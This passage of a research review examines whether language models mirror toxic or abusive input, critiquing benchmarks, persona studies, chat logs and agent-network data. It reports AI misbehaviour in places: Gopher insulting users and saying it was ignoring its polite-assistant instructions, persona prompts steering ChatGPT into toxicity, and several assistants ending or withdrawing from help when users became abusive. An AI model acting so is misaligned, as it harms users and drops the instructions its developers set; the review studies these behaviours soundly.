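*GLM-130B* (2022) also found that more toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, both in GPT-3 and in a Chinese-English model with 130 billion parameters. It scored only the first complete sentence of each continuation, because Perspective's scores seemed to increase with length. Studies that score whole continuations can make a model look more toxic just because it writes more.

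### How much assistant training weakens the link

In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared base models with models that had been through assistant training. They collected 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, mostly from real web pages. They cut whole documents in half, rather than single sentences, so the prompts average about 400 tokens. They ran a sample of 5,000 prompts per language on 62 models from 2024 or earlier, with ten continuations for each prompt. They did not test every model in every language.

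Jain and colleagues tested base models, instruction-tuned models (trained on example answers) and preference-tuned models (also trained on choices between answers). The table gives the correlation between the toxicity of the prompt and that of the continuation.

| Type of model | All prompts | Low-toxicity prompts | High-toxicity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.65 | not reported | not reported |
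| Instruction-tuned | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Preference-tuned | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The link is strongest in base models, as the training-data explanation predicts. Assistant training weakens it but doesn't remove it. Base models were also the most toxic on average, while the other two groups barely differed from each other.

Preference-tuned models followed the prompt more than instruction-tuned ones, which is surprising because they have usually had more safety training. The last two columns show that the gap comes from mild prompts. Preference-tuned models tracked differences among these more closely, so a very clean prompt got a very clean continuation. Among highly toxic prompts, the link between prompt and continuation was weak in both groups. Jain and colleagues conclude that preference-tuned models are better protected against highly toxic prompts. This is plausible, but 0.16 and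 0.18 are too close to show that they are better protected than instruction-tuned ones.

The correlations in the last two columns are lower partly because each column covers only part of the range of prompt toxicity, and a correlation usually shrinks over a narrower range. It is fairer to compare the two columns with each other, and the fall from 0.43 to 0.16 is still large. A weak correlation for the most toxic prompts could mean that the model's output stays mild however toxic the prompt gets, or that its output is already as toxic as it can be. The lower average toxicity of these models makes the first explanation more likely.

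### What a correlation of 0.65 means

A correlation measures how tightly two sets of scores go together and leaves open how far one moves when the other does. The two are related by

r = slope × (spread of prompt scores ÷ spread of continuation scores)

where the slope is the rise in the continuation's score for each one-point rise in the prompt's, and the spreads are standard deviations. Take two invented models and prompts with a spread of 0.3. The first model's continuations rise from 0.05 for the cleanest prompts to 0.15 for the most toxic, with almost no scatter. Its correlation is close to 1, but its users would hardly notice the difference. The second model's continuations rise from 0.05 to 0.65, with a random scatter of 0.3 around that line. Its correlation is only about 0.5, though it mirrors toxicity six times as strongly.

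In Jain and colleagues' study, a straight-line fit to the prompts' toxicity scores accounts for about 42% of the variation in continuation scores for the base models, 24% for the preference-tuned models and 19% for the instruction-tuned ones (these figures are the squared correlations). Much of what makes a particular continuation toxic is therefore something other than the prompt's toxicity, and prompts at every level of toxicity were followed by continuations at every level.

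These figures would also be lower for the text people normally type. Jain and colleagues selected documents from all four quarters of the toxicity scale, so their prompts vary far more in toxicity than everyday requests do, and a wider spread raises the correlation even if the slope stays the same.

The toxic and clean prompts are also not matched, because toxic web pages differ from clean ones in subject and vocabulary as well as hostility. A pornographic page will have a sexually explicit continuation whatever its tone, and Perspective will score both the prompt and the continuation as toxic. Separating hostility from subject matter would require hostile and civil versions of the same passage, which none of these datasets has.

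### Tests published in 2026

In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave toxic and non-toxic prompts of the same kind to seven openly downloadable models from 2022 to 2024. Versions labelled "Instruct" were trained as assistants.

| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 21.7% |
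| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 98.4% | 20.9% |
| Bloom 7B | 95.6% | 10.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.0% | 5.9% |

Zhang and colleagues describe these percentages as average toxicity scores, but that can't be right. They report an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B on toxic prompts, and an average score can't be higher than the average of the maximums. The percentages are more likely the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation.

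In Llama, assistant training reduced mirroring by one measure and increased it by another. The gap between the rates of toxic answers to toxic and non-toxic prompts shrank from 78 percentage points to 60, but the ratio between those rates grew from about 5 to about 24. The ratio grew because training nearly eliminated toxic answers to non-toxic prompts but reduced toxic answers to toxic prompts by a much smaller proportion. In Mistral, the gap hardly changed.

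Zhang and colleagues also read some of the toxic outputs. The type of toxicity usually carried over from the prompt, so profane prompts led to more profanity and sexually explicit prompts to more sexual content, but the severity did not carry over consistently. The evidence for this is thin, because they chose the outputs arbitrarily from those that scored at least 0.7 and print only a handful. Because the sample includes only toxic outputs, it also can't show how often a profane prompt led to something harmless.

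*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) explicitly asked chat models to complete 1,200 toxic prompts from the 2020 dataset in about 150 words each, under a system prompt that called the model a helpful assistant. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote a toxic answer 3.2% of the time, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 62.8% for the same model. Most of the difference could come from how the two studies count toxic answers. The 3.2% figure is the share of individual answers that were toxic. If each answer carries a 3.2% risk, the chance of at least one toxic answer in 25 is about 56%.

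The study focused mainly on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The table shows the share of toxic answers from ordinary assistant models and from comparable reasoning models. Some of the reasoning models were trained on worked examples of reasoning, while others, called distilled models, were trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Ordinary assistant | Trained on worked reasoning | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
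|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.3% | 39.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.3% | 40.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.3% | 44.8% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | not tested | 12.6% |

Training on worked examples increased toxicity in all three model sizes, while distillation raised it in two models and lowered it in the other two. The ordinary version of Qwen3 4B, a newer model, gave toxic answers 7.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the "thinking" version. Kini and colleagues argue that reasoning training, which is aimed at mathematics and code, can weaken earlier safety training when nothing in the process rewards keeping it. The mixed results for distillation suggest that the effect depends on how the model is trained.

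However, every prompt in this experiment was toxic. Without clean prompts for comparison, the results can't show mirroring. A model could also score badly just by following the instruction to continue the text. For example, one prompt is an obscene complaint that nobody in the country cares about the elderly, and a model that follows the instruction might add 150 words in the same voice. The models are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading chatbots of 2026.

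### Continuing a text and replying to a person

Continuing a toxic passage with more toxic text is a sign of competence in a base model, because a rant is usually followed by more of the rant. A chatbot instead writes a reply to the user, and someone replying to a hateful message may well object to it.

*Scaling Language Models* includes the best direct comparison of the two tasks. It tested Gopher as a dialogue partner without further training, by placing a description of a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant and the start of a conversation before the user's words. The toxic prompts were adapted into things a user might say. When Gopher simply continued text, larger models responded to toxic prompts with more toxicity. In dialogue, toxicity mostly fell slightly with model size, except for the most toxic prompts. The paper adds that a separate study found much the same with other models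 and another classifier.

The same network can therefore follow a hostile text closely in one setting and not in the other. But the experiment changed two things at once, since the description both made Gopher a participant in a conversation and told it to be polite. A version that set up a conversation without asking for politeness would have shown how much of the improvement came from replying alone. The description also did not reliably prevent toxic replies. When another team used Gopher to generate adversarial questions, the assistant that had been told to be polite insulted the user and recited discriminatory jokes, sometimes after saying that it was ignoring its instructions.

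Real requests seem to elicit less toxicity than web text. Jain and colleagues gave multilingual models a sample of real chatbot conversations, translated into several languages, and found less toxicity than with their own prompts, which came from web text. They suspect that assistant training protects models better against what users type than against raw web pages, and they warn that web text may not represent conversations with chatbots.

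Continuation tests also miss toxicity that a user requests in clean language. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) found that ChatGPT consistently gave toxic answers to "Generate an insult using alliteration" and 20 variations on it. Because these requests are civil, a chatbot that grants them but stays polite when a user is abusive would show little or no mirroring, however toxic its output.

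These tests are most relevant when a chatbot is asked to continue a text, such as a story with a bigoted narrator or a user's half-written angry letter. They may also matter for a product like Grok, which in July 2025 was instructed to reflect the tone of the thread it was replying to. They provide the weakest evidence about how a chatbot responds to a user's insults, because the test prompts are fragments of web pages that aren't aimed at anyone in the conversation.

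## Experiments with hostile conversations

Experiments that put hostility into the conversation more closely resemble a user insulting a chatbot, but many of them ask the model to write someone else's side of the argument. Models have produced plenty of abuse when writing as a Reddit user, a villain or an angry driver. They have rarely given toxic replies when answering as assistants, though some newer models stop helping.

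### Writing as a Reddit user or "a bad person"

Baheti and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The two models they tested leaned towards agreeing with offensive comments, but neither was acting as an assistant. The prompt for GPT-3 described the text as a conversation "between multiple people on Reddit", so GPT-3 was predicting what the next Reddit user would write.

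In a further test, the researchers compared DialoGPT with Blender, a Facebook chatbot whose final training used 5,000 polite conversations. Two people read the models' replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. They judged 14% of Blender's replies offensive, compared with 26% of DialoGPT's. But Blender agreed with the offensive comment 26% of the time, compared with 21% for DialoGPT, a difference that could be due to chance. Blender also disagreed twice as often (14% compared with 7%), perhaps because more of its replies made sense and an incoherent reply rarely takes a side. Polite training may well have reduced offensive replies, although Blender was also a larger model. Agreement, which often began with phrases like "I know right?", doesn't seem to have fallen.

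Assistant training made ChatGPT much harder to provoke, but a system prompt could undo that. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo one of 90 personas by telling it to speak exactly like, for example, Muhammad Ali, Steve Jobs or "a bad person". Most of the requests asked it to "say something bad about" a country, a religion, a profession or another subject. The researchers collected five answers to each request and kept the highest toxicity score.

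| Persona | Average toxicity score | Chance of answering a request for something toxic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |
| Dictators (15 of them) | 0.40 | 86% |
| Businesspeople (6 of them) | 0.15 | 52% |

The persona affected whether the model answered at least as much as how it answered. Because the requests stayed the same, the extra toxicity came from the developer's instruction rather than from mirroring the user. This supports the idea that instructions can override a model's usual caution. However, the requests asked for something nasty, so these scores don't show how the model would have answered a harmless question as "a bad person".

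A persona can also come from someone's own writing. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had models write as particular social media users. About 5% of those users' comments were toxic. When given a sample of a user's posts, the models also produced toxic text and tended to exaggerate the toxicity. The toxicity of the input matters here, as it does in mirroring, but the models were copying a user's style rather than replying to that user.

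### Five quarrels over parking

*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026), by Tantucci and Culpeper, did more than any other study to spread the idea that ChatGPT returns insults. The two linguists, who proposed the reciprocity principle, used five real disputes over parking spaces that participants had filmed and posted on YouTube. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 the human conversation so far, asked for "the most plausible response" by one named speaker to another, and then asked it to explain its choice. This gave them a ChatGPT alternative to each human reply.

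To compare the two sets of lines, they scored the rudeness of every turn:

score = (2 × impolite constructions) + impolite words + personalisation + scaled word count

An impolite construction is a stock pattern, such as a standard form of threat or "you" followed by an insult. Personalisation adds a point if the rudeness in the turn is directed at "you". The scaled word count is the turn's length in standard deviations above or below the average.

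"You fucking idiot" gets 2 points for one construction, 2 for two impolite words and 1 for "you", for a total of 5 before adjusting for length. In the paper's worked examples, one word has a scaled length of −1.3 and six words have −0.4. Three words would therefore have about −0.9, which makes the final score about 4.1.

The formula measures how much effort a speaker puts into being rude, not how offensive the result is, and some of its scores are odd. "Idiot!" by itself scores 2 + 1 − 1.3 = 1.7, but a courteous 20-word sentence scores 1.9 for its length alone. Sarcasm adds nothing to the score because Tantucci and Culpeper recorded it separately. Culpeper's earlier research suggested that people can find unconventional rudeness more offensive than a stock insult, so the formula may underrate sarcastic speakers.

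That matters because ChatGPT was more sarcastic than the people. Its turns contained implied rudeness, mostly sarcasm, 27% of the time, compared with 9% for the human turns. The human turns still scored 0.53 points higher on average, at about 1.6 against 1.0, largely because people swore more. In one dispute, a driver threatened to smash another man's glasses into his face, and the man swore at the driver. ChatGPT's alternative reply was "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?"

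ChatGPT's predicted replies were sometimes ruder than what the real speaker said. When a woman joined the same dispute, she said "Excuse me" and politely asked the man to move. ChatGPT had predicted that she would tell him to "get a grip".

ChatGPT's rudeness rose by 0.08 points per turn, or 1.2 points over 15 turns. In one line, it threatened to scratch someone's car with a key. The manuscript gives the 95% interval for the per-turn rise as 0.1 to 0.14, which doesn't contain 0.08. Its appendix gives 0.01 to 0.14, so the 0.1 is almost certainly a misprint. With the corrected interval, the rise over 15 turns could be anywhere from 0.15 to 2.1 points.

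Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that continued exposure to rudeness gradually overrode ChatGPT's safeguards. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT was predicting the next line of a worsening quarrel. The two linguists had found in earlier work that human quarrels tend to get worse, so a good prediction for turn 15 would be ruder than one for turn 2, even if the earlier insults had no effect on the safeguards. The regression relates ChatGPT's rudeness to the turn number but not to the rudeness of the turn it was answering, so it can't distinguish these explanations. One way to distinguish them would be to show ChatGPT a late, hostile turn without the quarrel that led up to it.

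The choice of task is a bigger problem. The researchers write that they asked ChatGPT to respond to people and not to reproduce human conversations. But asking for the most plausible thing one angry stranger would say to another is asking for a prediction, and a courteous answer would often have been a bad one. ChatGPT itself called one of its answers "the projected reply" when explaining it. The study shows that ChatGPT's training didn't stop it from writing threats and abuse for a character, although it usually toned down what the real people had said. It doesn't show an assistant insulting its user, because nobody in the experiment insulted ChatGPT.

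Public accounts of the study mostly omit this distinction. *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, a press release from the linguists' own university, Lancaster, opens by claiming that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". The study also appears in an international database of AI incidents, where the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* (2026) describes a chatbot that "sometimes overrides safety constraints".

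*ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected on different grounds, saying that the model was GPT-4o, which is no longer available. That is a good reason not to apply the figures to current products, but newer models could still do the same, since any model that is good at predicting people might well write abusive lines for an angry driver.

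Quan and Chen (2025), whose work Tantucci and Culpeper cite, ran a more direct test and got a different result. They sent ChatGPT 4.0 polite and deliberately impolite prompts, and its answers to the impolite ones were less engaged but not clearly rude.

### An abusive agent and six assistants

In *The Toxicity Echo Effect*, Takács had one model send abusive messages to another over 12 rounds. The attacker, Mistral 7B, had instructions to write "intentionally toxic, aggressive, or inflammatory content". The targets were six openly downloadable models from 2024 or earlier, acting as helpful assistants. The Detoxify classifier scored every message, and a score above 0.5 counted as toxic.

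By this measure, 98.1% of the attacker's messages were toxic, compared with only 1.7% of the assistant's replies (68 of 4,050). The toxic replies mostly repeated the attacker's words, so even 1.7% overstates the assistant's hostility. In one, the assistant listed the insults it had received, such as "your opinion is worthless", and wrote a calm response to each. In another, it quoted an insult as an example of what not to say and suggested a kinder wording.

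A person reading these replies would see an assistant trying to help. Detoxify, however, scores the message as a whole and mostly or entirely ignores quotation marks and the purpose of the quotation. A sentence that insults "you" can therefore raise the score whether the assistant means it or is quoting it back. Takács argues that repeated insults could still upset a reader, which is possible, but the experiment had no human participants.

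Takács checked for repetition by counting pairs of adjacent words that appeared in both the attacker's messages and the toxic replies, and found such pairs in 30 of the 31 dialogues with a toxic reply. This is a weak test, since unrelated English texts often share pairs like "of the". The printed examples are better evidence that the assistants were quoting the attacker.

The write-up's counts of dialogues don't agree. It reports 850 dialogues, 400 with the abusive agent and 450 ordinary ones for comparison. But the percentages for individual models imply only 50 abusive dialogues per model, or 300 in all, and 4,050 replies at 12 per dialogue would make 337.5 dialogues. The write-up also gives the number of toxic dialogues as 68 in one place and 31 everywhere else.

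These errors make little difference to the main result. The breakdown by model adds up to 68 toxic replies in 31 dialogues, so only the total number of replies is in doubt. The toxic share would be 1.9% with 300 full dialogues and 1.4% with 400. The write-up also omits the rate of toxic replies in ordinary conversations, which matters more because the increase caused by the abuse is unknown without it.

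Takács also suggests that long exposure wears down a model's safety training, because the first toxic reply came, on average, between rounds 3 and 6. Chance alone would produce much the same timing. If a dialogue has *k* toxic replies scattered at random over 12 rounds, the average position of the first is

(12 + 1) ÷ (*k* + 1)

If toxic replies were spread at random through a dialogue, the first would come on average at round 6.5 in a dialogue with one toxic reply, 4.3 with two and 3.3 with three. The toxic dialogues had about two toxic replies on average, so the timing of the first is no evidence that the assistants became less safe as the abuse went on.

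### How newer assistants respond to abuse

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment with recent assistants, which measures whether they keep helping. In each conversation, the user starts with an ordinary request about coding, facts, planning or writing. Over the next four messages, the user becomes frustrated, then insulting, then personally abusive, and finally keeps up the abuse. The researchers ran eight such scripts three times each in both English and Chinese, for a total of 48 conversations per model. They used the model versions available in July 2026 and added no system prompt of their own.

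Three judge models labelled each reply by majority vote. A reply "ends the conversation" if it states unconditionally that the assistant won't continue and offers no way to resume. It "steps back" if it withdraws in some lesser way, for example by pausing until the user is ready. The other three labels can overlap with these. The table shows the share of replies to the fifth and last message that received each label.

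| Model | Ends the conversation | Steps back | Offers further help | Does some work on a task | Objects to the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 31% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 50% | 33% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 52% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 100% | 17% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 100% | 15% | 98% |
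| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 83% | 79% | 75% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 100% | 92% | 75% |

The differences are too large to be due to chance, although a result of 0 out of 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Both Claude models always offered to help but rarely did any of the work in the same reply, while Grok 4.5 usually objected to the abuse and carried on with the task. Grok's response was unexpected, given its hostile posts in July 2025.

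Gemini's endings seem more like giving way to an angry user than retaliating. A typical one was "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", and none of its final replies objected to the user's tone. Such announcements didn't reliably end the conversation. Four replies to the fourth message announced an end, but only one of those assistants announced it again after the fifth.

The two OpenAI models behaved very differently, so a company's general approach doesn't determine how its assistants handle abuse. Later training decisions may explain the difference, but Guey and colleagues tested each model through an online service, where hidden instructions or safety filters could also have affected the responses.

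Assistants seem more likely to leave a conversation when the user insults them than when the user only complains. In a smaller comparison, where the user stayed frustrated but never became insulting, the assistant left 1 of 64 conversations. With abusive versions of the same two scripts, it left 11 of 96. The two conditions also differed in wording and repetition, so this is only weak evidence that the abuse itself causes assistants to leave.

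The labels for stepping back are less reliable than those for ending a conversation, because the judge models agreed less with human coders on them. The judges also saw only the last message and its reply. If that message contained only abuse, the assistant may have had no task to work on, which would make a low rate of work easier to excuse. But all eight models received the same messages, so this can't explain why Grok 4.5 kept working and Claude Fable 5 mostly didn't.

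The study didn't count insults, sarcasm or apologies, which is its biggest limitation for the question of mirroring. If a reply called the user an idiot and then fixed the code, the table would count it only as work on the task. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) contains a definition that would fill this gap. It describes two ways a model can lose its composure with a hostile user. The model can mock, insult or tell off the user, or it can collapse into self-criticism, endless apology or giving up. The second is as much a failure as the first, but a toxicity classifier would usually miss it because the insults are aimed at the assistant itself.

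Experiments would need to treat profanity separately, because a count of swear words can't distinguish an assistant that swears along with a friendly user from one that swears at the user. OpenAI revised its published rules for ChatGPT's behaviour in August 2026. According to Viltovsky, in *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* ("ChatGPT has started swearing"), the assistant avoids profanity by default, but the context, the user's style or the earlier conversation can override this without an explicit request. The rules therefore allow the assistant to swear along with a friendly user, but not to swear at the user.

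Rudeness can also make an answer worse without making it rude, so a drop in quality is not evidence of a hostile tone. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,500 prompts in three languages at five levels of politeness. Polite prompts raised the average quality of answers by up to 11%, and impolite ones lowered it, but the effect varied with the language and the model. Tone changed the quality of Llama's answers the most and had less effect on GPT's.

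Researchers have studied agreement with prejudice in recent assistants less than withdrawal. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models agreed with sexist statements in German or disagreed with anti-sexist ones. The rates were low overall and highest in models with little or no safety training. They were also higher for statements about men than for statements about women, just as models are more willing to write jokes about men. But judging a list of statements is easier than answering a user who slips the same opinion into a conversation and expects sympathy, which is closer to what Baheti and colleagues' early models failed to do well.

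### Whose voice the model was using

Companion chatbots, which play a friend or romantic partner, fall between fictional characters and assistants. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examined conversations with them that users had shared online. The chatbots played along about 45% of the time when a user's messages suddenly became harassing, and 60% to 70% of the time when they suddenly became sexual or violent. These rates may not be typical, because users chose which conversations to share and some of the abuse may have been part of an agreed role-play.

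The table arranges the main studies by the voice that the model was using.

| Voice | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another Reddit user | Baheti and colleagues | Models agreed with offensive comments almost twice as often as with safe ones |
| An assigned character | Deshpande and colleagues | "A bad person" raised the toxicity score from 0.11 to 0.62 |
| A named person in a quarrel | *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* | ChatGPT was less rude than the people but more often sarcastic |
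| A companion | *Illusions of Intimacy* | Chatbots played along with about 45% of bursts of harassment |
| An assistant facing an abusive agent | Takács | 1.7% of replies scored as toxic, nearly all of them repeating the abuse |
| An assistant facing an abusive user | Guey and colleagues | 16% of final replies ended the conversation; returned insults not counted |

The studies used models of different ages and counted different things, so the table can't show how much the voice alone matters. The persona study is better evidence because it kept the model and the requests the same. It also shows that playing a character isn't enough to make a model toxic, as "a good person" scored slightly lower than no persona. The effect depends on whether hostility suits the character. A kind reply to a threat would be out of character for an angry driver but is what an assistant is supposed to give.

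The people who receive the replies can't always tell the two apart. Grok's instructions in July 2025 to reflect the tone of a post put it in much the same position as GPT-3 in Baheti and colleagues' experiment, where the model predicted what the next person in the thread would write. The difference was that the public could read Grok's replies.

None of the studies above compared a model's replies in a character's voice with its replies as the assistant. To test the difference directly, researchers could run the parking disputes twice on the same current model. In one version, the model would predict the next line of the man whose glasses were under threat. In the other, a user would type the driver's threats to the assistant. Polite versions of the same lines would show how much of any rudeness was mirrored, and readers would have to label insults, sarcasm, agreement and withdrawal separately.

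## What records of real use show

Experiments can show that a model sometimes returns an insult or treats two users differently, but not how often this happens to ordinary users. Records of real conversations are better evidence of that. In the published records, users had requested or provoked most of the toxic content, and a user's name rarely led to a harmful stereotype in the answer.

### Who made the conversation toxic

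In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) studied LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations that about 210,000 people had with chatbots on a free website between April and August 2023. Most of the models were small, with around 13 billion parameters, and much less strictly moderated than ChatGPT, so the results show how old models behaved with few restraints.

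The researchers first kept the 777,000 conversations in English. Many came from scripts rather than people. One prompt, which told the model to write a single dot and wait, appeared almost 1,000 times. To remove the scripts, they dropped any opening message that appeared more than three times, as well as messages whose first or last 25 characters were identical. This removed 62% of the English conversations and left 295,000.

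The filter probably also removed some popular requests typed by people. "Tell me a joke about women" is 26 characters long, and if several people had typed it, the filter would have treated their requests as scripted. This makes the filtered set a poor source for counting refused jokes but a better one for studying toxicity, which was highest in role play and also high in creative writing.

Every message in the set came with scores from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which rates text from 0 to 1 for harassment, violence, sexual content and other categories. Schneider and colleagues randomly sampled 500 conversations that had at least one message scoring 0.25 or more. They found the most toxic message in each conversation, read back to see what had led to it, and sorted the causes into five types.

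| Category | What led to the most toxic message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded | A request that only a toxic answer could fulfil | A user asks for a speech by Hitler about Jews |
| Provoked | A request that invited toxicity, though a mild answer would also have fulfilled it | A user tells the model to be a pirate who has permission to insult them |
| Hinted | A request that left room for toxicity without inviting it | A user wants funnier names for a 1942 newsreel company, and the model suggests "Sink the Japanese" |
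| Emotional reaction | Annoyance at the other side's messages | A user swears at the model after it offers some example code |
| Voluntary | Nothing earlier in the conversation | A user opens with a toxic request |

Users were the main source of toxicity. They made all the demands and provocations that led to toxicity, and they also wrote most of the voluntary toxicity, in their opening messages. The models rarely became toxic unprompted, and when they did, the request was usually confusing. For example, one user asked for a "non-erotic" dialogue that included a sexual word, and the model wrote an erotic one.

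The emotional reactions are the most relevant to mirroring, and all of them came from users, typically after a refusal or a poor answer. Schneider and colleagues add that even these lightly moderated models reacted with hostility only when users had told them to, as in role play. This fits the experiments in which assistants rarely insulted an abusive user.

The method could easily miss milder mirroring, though, because the researchers classified only the most toxic message in each conversation. If a user's swearing scored 0.9 and the model's sarcastic reply scored 0.4, they would classify the conversation as an emotional reaction by the user and leave the model's reply unclassified. The sample also can't show how often conversations turn toxic, because the researchers picked conversations that already had.

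### Why toxic requests can look like mirroring

A log can show a strong link between toxic messages and toxic replies even if the model never returns an insult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send 1,000 toxic messages. In 900 of them they request toxic content, and the model supplies it half the time. In the other 100 they insult the model, and it always stays polite. Then

P(toxic reply | toxic message) = (900 × 0.5 + 100 × 0) ÷ 1,000 = 45%

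If only 1% of replies to clean messages are toxic, the model will seem to mirror its users strongly, even though it is only following their requests.

Comparing scores alone can also lead to the opposite mistake, concluding that the model turned toxic by itself when the user had asked it to play a bully. In one conversation from the study, a user asked the model to play a character and then described an arrogant 20-year-old who enjoys bullying. The description scored only 0.1, but the model's reply scored 0.6.

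The scores were sometimes wrong. Schneider and colleagues disagreed with the moderation tool in 8% of the 500 conversations. In 4.6% the tool was plainly wrong, as when it flagged a programmer's question about how to remove "children", meaning the elements nested inside another element of a web page. In the other 3.4% the message was toxic only in some contexts, such as a complaint that Japan discriminates severely against women. The 8% covers only false alarms, because the sample excluded conversations in which every message scored below 0.25. The tool also missed some serious cases, including a request for a graphic sexual story about a 13-year-old girl, which it scored 0.

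Schneider and colleagues found that users cause most of the toxicity, and they conclude that strict regulation of language models doesn't seem necessary, "assuming that users do not intentionally abuse them". That is a large assumption, because many users in their sample asked for toxic content on purpose. They also suggest that developers could be more lenient when a user asks for such content, though they accept that models should refuse some hateful requests. Leniency makes sense for a chatbot playing a pirate who insults a willing user, but less so for a speech attacking Jews, because the people it harms didn't ask for it.

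In the same records, users may also be matching the model's manners. Their second messages used "please" much more often than their first, addressed the model as "you" more often, and were shorter and simpler. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people begin by treating the chatbot as a machine and then, after reading a fluent reply, treat it more like a person or copy its style. They call this a conjecture. The difference could also arise because many users leave after one message, so the second messages come from a different and perhaps more patient group.

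### Agents that talk to each other

Chirper.ai, launched in 2023, is a social network where AI agents write all the posts. A person describes a character, and an agent based on it then posts, comments and follows other agents without further human help. For *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) collected 10.4 million posts and comments by about 75,000 agents and analysed the English ones, about three-quarters of the total. Most of the models were already old when the study appeared. Nous-Capybara, an openly downloadable model, generated 48% of the content, GPT-3.5 Turbo 35%, and GPT-4 only 0.3%.

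The researchers scored the text with Detoxify, the classifier from Takács's experiment, and counted the top 10% of scores as toxic. A fixed threshold of 0.5 led to the same findings. They then defined two measures for each agent:

influence-driven rate = toxic comments on toxic posts ÷ toxic posts the agent commented on

spontaneous rate = toxic comments on non-toxic posts ÷ all the agent's toxic comments

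The first measure comes closest to capturing mirroring, but it needs a comparison with clean posts. An agent that answers 30% of toxic posts with a toxic comment is mirroring only if it does so less often on clean ones. The second measure doesn't supply that comparison, because it divides by the agent's toxic comments instead of by the clean posts it answered. If only one of an agent's thousand comments is toxic, and it was on a clean post, the agent's spontaneous rate is 100%.

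Coppolillo and colleagues plot both rates without giving averages. They report a strong negative correlation (−0.81) between the two and conclude that some agents mainly react to toxic posts, while others are toxic without provocation and less influenced by what they read. Much of this correlation comes from how they defined the measures, as an example with two invented agents shows.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
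|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts it commented on | 10 | 10 |
| Toxic comments on those posts | 1 | 8 |
| Toxic comments on clean posts | 2 | 2 |
| Influence-driven rate | 10% | 80% |
| Spontaneous rate | 2 of 3, or 67% | 2 of 10, or 20% |

Both agents wrote two toxic comments on clean posts. Agent B's spontaneous rate is lower only because its toxic comments on toxic posts increase the denominator. More reactive agents will therefore tend to have lower spontaneous rates even if they are just as toxic without provocation.

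### Exposure as a cause or a marker

Coppolillo and colleagues also tried to predict which agents would ever write a toxic comment. About 61% did, so guessing "yes" for every agent would be right 61% of the time. Simple classifiers that used only the number of toxic posts an agent had seen were right about 87% of the time. Out of 100 agents, the best classifier would correctly flag about 53 of the 61 that wrote toxic comments and wrongly flag about 6 of the other 39.

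This looks like strong evidence that exposure makes agents toxic, but "met" has a special meaning here. The platform doesn't document which posts an agent sees, so the researchers counted only the posts it had commented on. An agent that met 50 toxic posts had therefore also written at least 50 comments, and each was another chance to be toxic. Suppose each comment on a toxic post has a fixed 5% chance of being toxic, and no post has any effect on later comments. After *n* such comments,

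P(at least one toxic comment) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 40% after 10 comments and 92% after 50. The number of toxic posts would then predict toxicity well, even though nothing had built up in the agent.

The same arithmetic weakens the claim that repeated exposure raises the risk. The probability of a toxic comment rose with the number of toxic posts an agent had answered, but it also rose with the number of clean posts. Coppolillo and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated interaction is itself a risk, but the same pattern would appear if busier agents simply had more opportunities to produce a toxic comment. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could test whether an agent's total number of comments predicts toxicity just as well as the number of toxic posts it answered.

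Activity less easily explains why agents that had answered a given number of toxic posts were more likely to have written something toxic than agents that had answered the same number of clean ones. The most toxic posts had no clearly greater effect than moderately toxic ones. The toxic posts probably caused some of the difference, since the post an agent answers is normally part of its prompt, and toxic prompts lead to more toxic text in controlled experiments. Some of the difference may also arise because Detoxify can score a comment as toxic for quoting the post.

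The agent's description is another possible cause. An agent set up as a foul-mouthed wrestling fan may comment on heated posts and write heated comments even if the posts don't influence it. In the experiment by Deshpande and colleagues, adding a persona raised toxicity even though the requests stayed the same.

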